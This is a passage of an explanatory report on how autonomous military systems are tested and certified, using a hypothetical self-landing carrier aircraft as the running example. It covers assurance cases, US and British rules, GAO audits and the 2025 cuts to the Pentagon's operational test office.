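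Officials can limit how an updated system is used while the evidence builds up again. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and others called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small deployment, cautiously estimates the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and expands the deployment as safe operation raises that estimate. The carrier aircraft could make its first 30 landings with the new software in daylight and light wind, with the remote operator watching every one, before officials restored the rest of its certificate.

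## How does the evidence reach an acquisition decision?

The officials who decide whether to buy or field an autonomous system usually work from a summary of the evidence rather than running the trials or reading the proofs themselves. The summary has to show what each result supports and what it leaves unresolved. One format for this summary is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The Department of Defense lists assurance cases under acquisition and development strategy, so a programme should start one while it is still drafting requirements and add evidence as it arrives.

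### An assurance case for the carrier landing

An assurance case contains claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could be false. Evidence is a test result, a proof, an analysis or a service record. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are the premises it relies on without support. Teams divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly.

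For the carrier aircraft, the main claim is that the landing software is fit to land on the ship, or to abort and then try again or divert, within the limits of its certificate. A short case, with illustrative figures, might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements give a next step for every outcome that operators expect | Operational modelling, reviewed by pilots, deck crew and landing officers | The model includes everyone and everything that affects a landing |
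| The design or the procedures deal with every unsafe control action that analysts found | STPA, with a test for each resulting requirement | The control diagram shows everyone who can give the aircraft an order |
| The aircraft never diverts with less than 800 kg of fuel | Formal verification, for any number of approaches | No approach uses more than 220 kg |
| The aircraft lands or aborts correctly on at least 99% of approaches | Task-based certification, with 299 successful trials in a row | The trials have the same mix of conditions as real operations |
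| No important hazard is missing | None of the four methods | |
| Fewer than one approach in 100,000 ends in a crash | None of the four methods | |
| The mission is worth the remaining risk | None of the four methods | |

Evidence for one supported claim can test an assumption behind another, so the claims are stronger together. For example, testers can measure fuel use during the 299 trials to check the 220-kilogram limit assumed in the proof.

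A reader could easily conclude too much about crashes from a good set of trials. With 95% confidence, 299 approaches without a crash show only that the crash rate is below 1%. At ten landings a day, a 1% rate would mean a crash every ten days on average. Supporting the crash claim in the table by trials alone would take about 300,000 approaches without a crash. Proofs about fuel and height can rule out some kinds of crash, but not one caused by a broken hook.

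A commander must judge the claim about the mission. Tests cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable, because a risk that is unacceptable on a training flight might be acceptable in a war.

### The objection that people argue for what they want

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports each claim and stopping when they have enough. For the fuel claim, a team could report that 40 approaches used 150 kilograms on average, but the proof depends on the worst approach, so a sceptic would ask about the day with the longest queue. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has raised this objection to safety cases (assurance cases about safety) and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

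In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Defenders of assurance cases acknowledge this danger but reply that a written argument is easier to challenge than a set of test reports. A reviewer can write down what would make each claim false, and the team must answer every such challenge before the case is complete. For example, the fuel claim might fail if four aircraft arrive at the ship together, and the team could answer that challenge only by flying or simulating the queue. STPA is a good source of challenges because each loss scenario describes a way a claim could fail.

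This reply is reasonable if an independent reviewer challenges the case, with enough time and access to the raw data. The original objection still applies when the programme office both writes and reviews the case, however well it is laid out.

### What American programmes have to do

The guidebook does not require programmes to use any of the four methods, and the Department of Defense says it "is not a directive". According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. For an autonomous system, the main binding documents are a general instruction on testing, a directive on weapons and a manual on AI.

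Instruction 5000.89 covers test and evaluation across defence acquisition. Programmes must carry out developmental, operational and live-fire testing (which examines what weapons do to their targets and how well a system survives being hit). Decision-makers must be able to judge from the results how effective, suitable and survivable the system is, including against cyberattack. The guidebook still treated 5000.89 as the baseline in September 2025. However, *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), explains that the newer Instruction 5000.98 overrides anything in 5000.89 that conflicts with it on operational or live-fire testing. CSIAC's slides also show a future document on developmental testing, with the placeholder number "5000.DT". It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued that document or has revised 5000.89 since September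 2025.

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive would not cover an unarmed tanker that lands itself, but the guidebook recommends applying the same principles to it.

An autonomous weapon generally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research and engineering. The directive also requires realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. After the first operational test, any change to the system needs further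 testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, decides how much testing each new operating state requires.

The directive is due for revision. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and there is no confirmation that it has since appeared. Congress may also add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved some, though this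 approval alone does not make them law.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most specific of the three. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and no later version is known. It sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers may use three datasets to train, tune and check a model. To guard against confirmation bias, testers keep a fourth dataset that developers never see, with realistic scenarios, some faulty inputs and some conditions unlike those in training. For the carrier aircraft, this dataset could include images of a ship the developers had never photographed.

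The manual also requires testers to understand what a system is meant to do, how it should do it and what might stop it. An operational model and an STPA would help with that. But the manual's examples of scientific test methods are combinatorial testing, fuzz testing and differential testing (which compares how different versions or systems respond to the same input). A programme could satisfy these provisions without using operational modelling, STPA, formal verification or task-based certification.

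The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The network that flew the XQ-58A learned by reinforcement, so the manual would not cover it. Such an aircraft would still need operational testing under the general rules, but the procedures written for AI would not apply. The department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature.

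Instruction 5000.61, which is also binding, requires the department to accredit any model or simulation that supports its decisions, and each accreditation covers one intended use. If the Navy had accredited a simulator for training deck crews, the carrier team would need a new accreditation before using the simulator for evidence about aborts.

### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, a wider scope than the American directive on weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for how each organisation uses AI. A long-standing British defence standard also requires contractors to produce a safety case.

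American rules therefore require tests and approvals but leave the assurance case to a guidebook, while British rules also require a safety argument. The British approach has an advantage for autonomous systems because it gives the approving official an explicit list of claims and assumptions. But British rules already required a safety case for the Nimrod, and the one produced was bad. Requiring a safety case does not ensure that someone competent is available to challenge it.

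Both governments and 56 others have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but Russia and China have not. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, but does not specify test methods.

### The evidence in the guidebook

The guidebook cannot require anyone to use the four methods, so it has to give people reasons to use them. It offers much more evidence for some methods than for others.

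| Method | Evidence offered | What a programme manager can infer |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | The XQ-58A analysis, with counts of new issues and procedure changes | It found problems on a real aircraft after other reviews |
| Formal verification | A research programme | Specialists can make it work on demanding systems |
| Task-based certification | A 2014 framework for information systems | The idea has precedents in another field |
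| Operational modelling | No case study | The department considers it good practice |

The STPA case is the best of these because it has numbers and comes from a real flight test. But the numbers are counts of findings, and a manager defending a budget would also want to know what the findings saved.

A research programme is good evidence that a technique is feasible, but weaker evidence about an ordinary acquisition, where the contractor may have no specialists and the requirements may still be changing. The 2014 framework is weaker evidence still, because it predates the guidebook by eleven years and was written for an information system, which does not have to handle physical conditions such as crosswinds.

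The evidence is thinnest for operational modelling and task-based certification, which are used at the start and end of a programme, where mistakes are expensive. But the department describes the guidebook as a snapshot and intends to update it fairly often, so a later edition could include better cases.

### Whether anyone can check the case

Even before the staff cuts of 2025, reviewers had doubts about the Pentagon's capacity to test new technology. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) called for a "strategic shift" away from testing built around individual acquisitions. The board wanted testing to continue into training and operations, because people learn a great deal about a system's performance after its formal tests end. It also found that test methods for AI need to develop alongside the technology. It said the shift depended on a trained workforce,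 better infrastructure, digital engineering and clearer oversight.

Testers also need to know whether a system contains AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the defence think tank CNAS, warned of "hidden AI" in systems whose users and testers are unaware of it. On the carrier aircraft, a supplier might replace the hand-written program that smooths the wind readings with one that learned from data, and testers who weren't told would still treat it as ordinary code. CNAS recommended writing disclosure into contracts. It also recommended common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme did not have to build its own, and measures that let testers assess principles such as "equitability".

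CNAS asked for more caution, but it also argued that test safety policies should account for the different risk to human life when an aircraft has no crew, which could make some tests quicker and cheaper.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found similar weaknesses. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the policies for testing weapons. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO argued that the changes would let testers take part earlier instead of mostly reacting to what programmes give them, which could speed up delivery. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that most of the weapon programmes it reviewed did not fully follow leading practices for developing products quickly. Nine programmes had entered a rapid acquisition route since 2018 with several immature technologies and had made limited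 progress in maturing them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the department's rules for responsible AI. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. The office in charge of the rules had trouble with staffing and collaboration, and GAO recommended that it address its workforce needs and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss such problems. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) emphasised another of the audit's findings, that some AI projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines.

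### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office was back up to 45 posts by September.

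According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the land warfare unit went from 19 posts to 4, and had 5 in January 2026. The cyber unit fell from 10 to 5 and then recovered to 9. The units in GAO's table had 89 posts in total before the cut, so the figure of 126 probably includes directorates that no longer exist. The reorganisation abolished a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which is the kind of expertise the office would need to extend its AI manual to reinforcement learning.

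The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop of 35%. GAO found several reasons, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

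Under the AI manual, a programme needs the office's approval to depart from the manual's procedures only if its system is on the list. A programme that leaves the list may therefore lose an outside check on whether it followed those procedures.

Coverage is lowest for the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff warned GAO that the armed services could use rapid routes to avoid legally required operational and live-fire tests. They also said they were now responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields.

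Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the staff reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO concluded that troops are more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people will also document fewer faults.

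### Speed and independent testing

The cuts began a wider reform. In November 2025 Hegseth replaced the Pentagon's programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who manage groups of related programmes. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said. An AI strategy with the same priority followed in January 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems.

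At the end of September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule that officials issued on 30 November. It gives them until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's acquisition powers and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly operating. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The milestones Vincent lists cover personnel, powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

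Hegseth summed up the case for speed in his November speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If a weapon arrives two years late, troops may die for lack of it in the meantime. Cheap drones can also be better suited than expensive aircraft to learning in the field, since some losses are planned. The Defense Science Board's point about how much people learn after formal testing fits this argument.

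The case for independent testing is that a programme office wants to deliver and a contractor wants to be paid, so neither has much incentive to look for reasons to stop. When the reorganisation was announced, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton staff could not oversee critical programmes properly. Field use is also a poor substitute for some tests, because soldiers who would soon notice a drone crashing may take much longer to notice one reporting an occupied building as empty.

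Much of this disagreement should depend on the consequences of failure. Fast fielding makes most sense for a cheap drone that flies far from friendly troops and civilians and whose faults its users can see. It makes much less sense for an aircraft that lands on a ship among hundreds of sailors, or for any system whose faults could stay hidden until a war. The acquisition route does not reflect this difference, because a programme can enter the middle tier for schedule reasons regardless of how serious its failures might be.

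Early testing can serve both aims, so gaining one does not always mean giving up the other. GAO notes that programmes attribute some of their delays to problems found during testing. Operational modelling and STPA are meant to find such problems sooner, which would save time, but they need skilled people at the start of a programme. So far, the reforms have removed testers faster than they have moved them to earlier stages of programmes.

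Congress could settle part of the argument by deciding whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. GAO raised that question in its review of the test office, though it made no formal recommendations. Lawmakers had also told the office to report on the effects of its reorganisation within 60 days of an appropriations act, but they had not received the report by May 2026.

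### Does any programme record show a benefit?

None of the audits, policies and studies above links operational modelling, STPA, formal verification or task-based certification to the cost, schedule or later defects of a fielded defence programme. Programme offices may hold records that do, but as far as these sources show, none is public. The Rolls-Royce engine analysis comes closest because its predictions matched later shutdowns, but the account of it gives no cost or schedule figures.

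The Pentagon is not well equipped to produce this evidence. GAO found that the operational test office relies on a contractor-managed repository of test data, and asked whether the department needs its own. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that federal agencies collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. A collection of these lessons would be a natural place to record which methods a programme used.

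A useful record would have to include faults found after fielding. Suppose STPA finds 50 faults before a system is fielded. If 5 more appear in the next two years, the analysis caught 91% of the known faults. If 150 more appear, it caught 25%, even though the count of 50 is the same. The record should also give the hours spent on the analysis and the cost of each repair, before and after fielding.

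Comparing programmes that chose a method such as STPA with those that did not could still mislead, because well-run programmes are more likely to choose it and would probably have had fewer faults anyway. The new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems might be able to avoid this by assigning STPA facilitators at random. If 20 programmes wanted a facilitator and there were enough for 10, the manager could draw lots, then count the faults that emerged in each group over the next two years.
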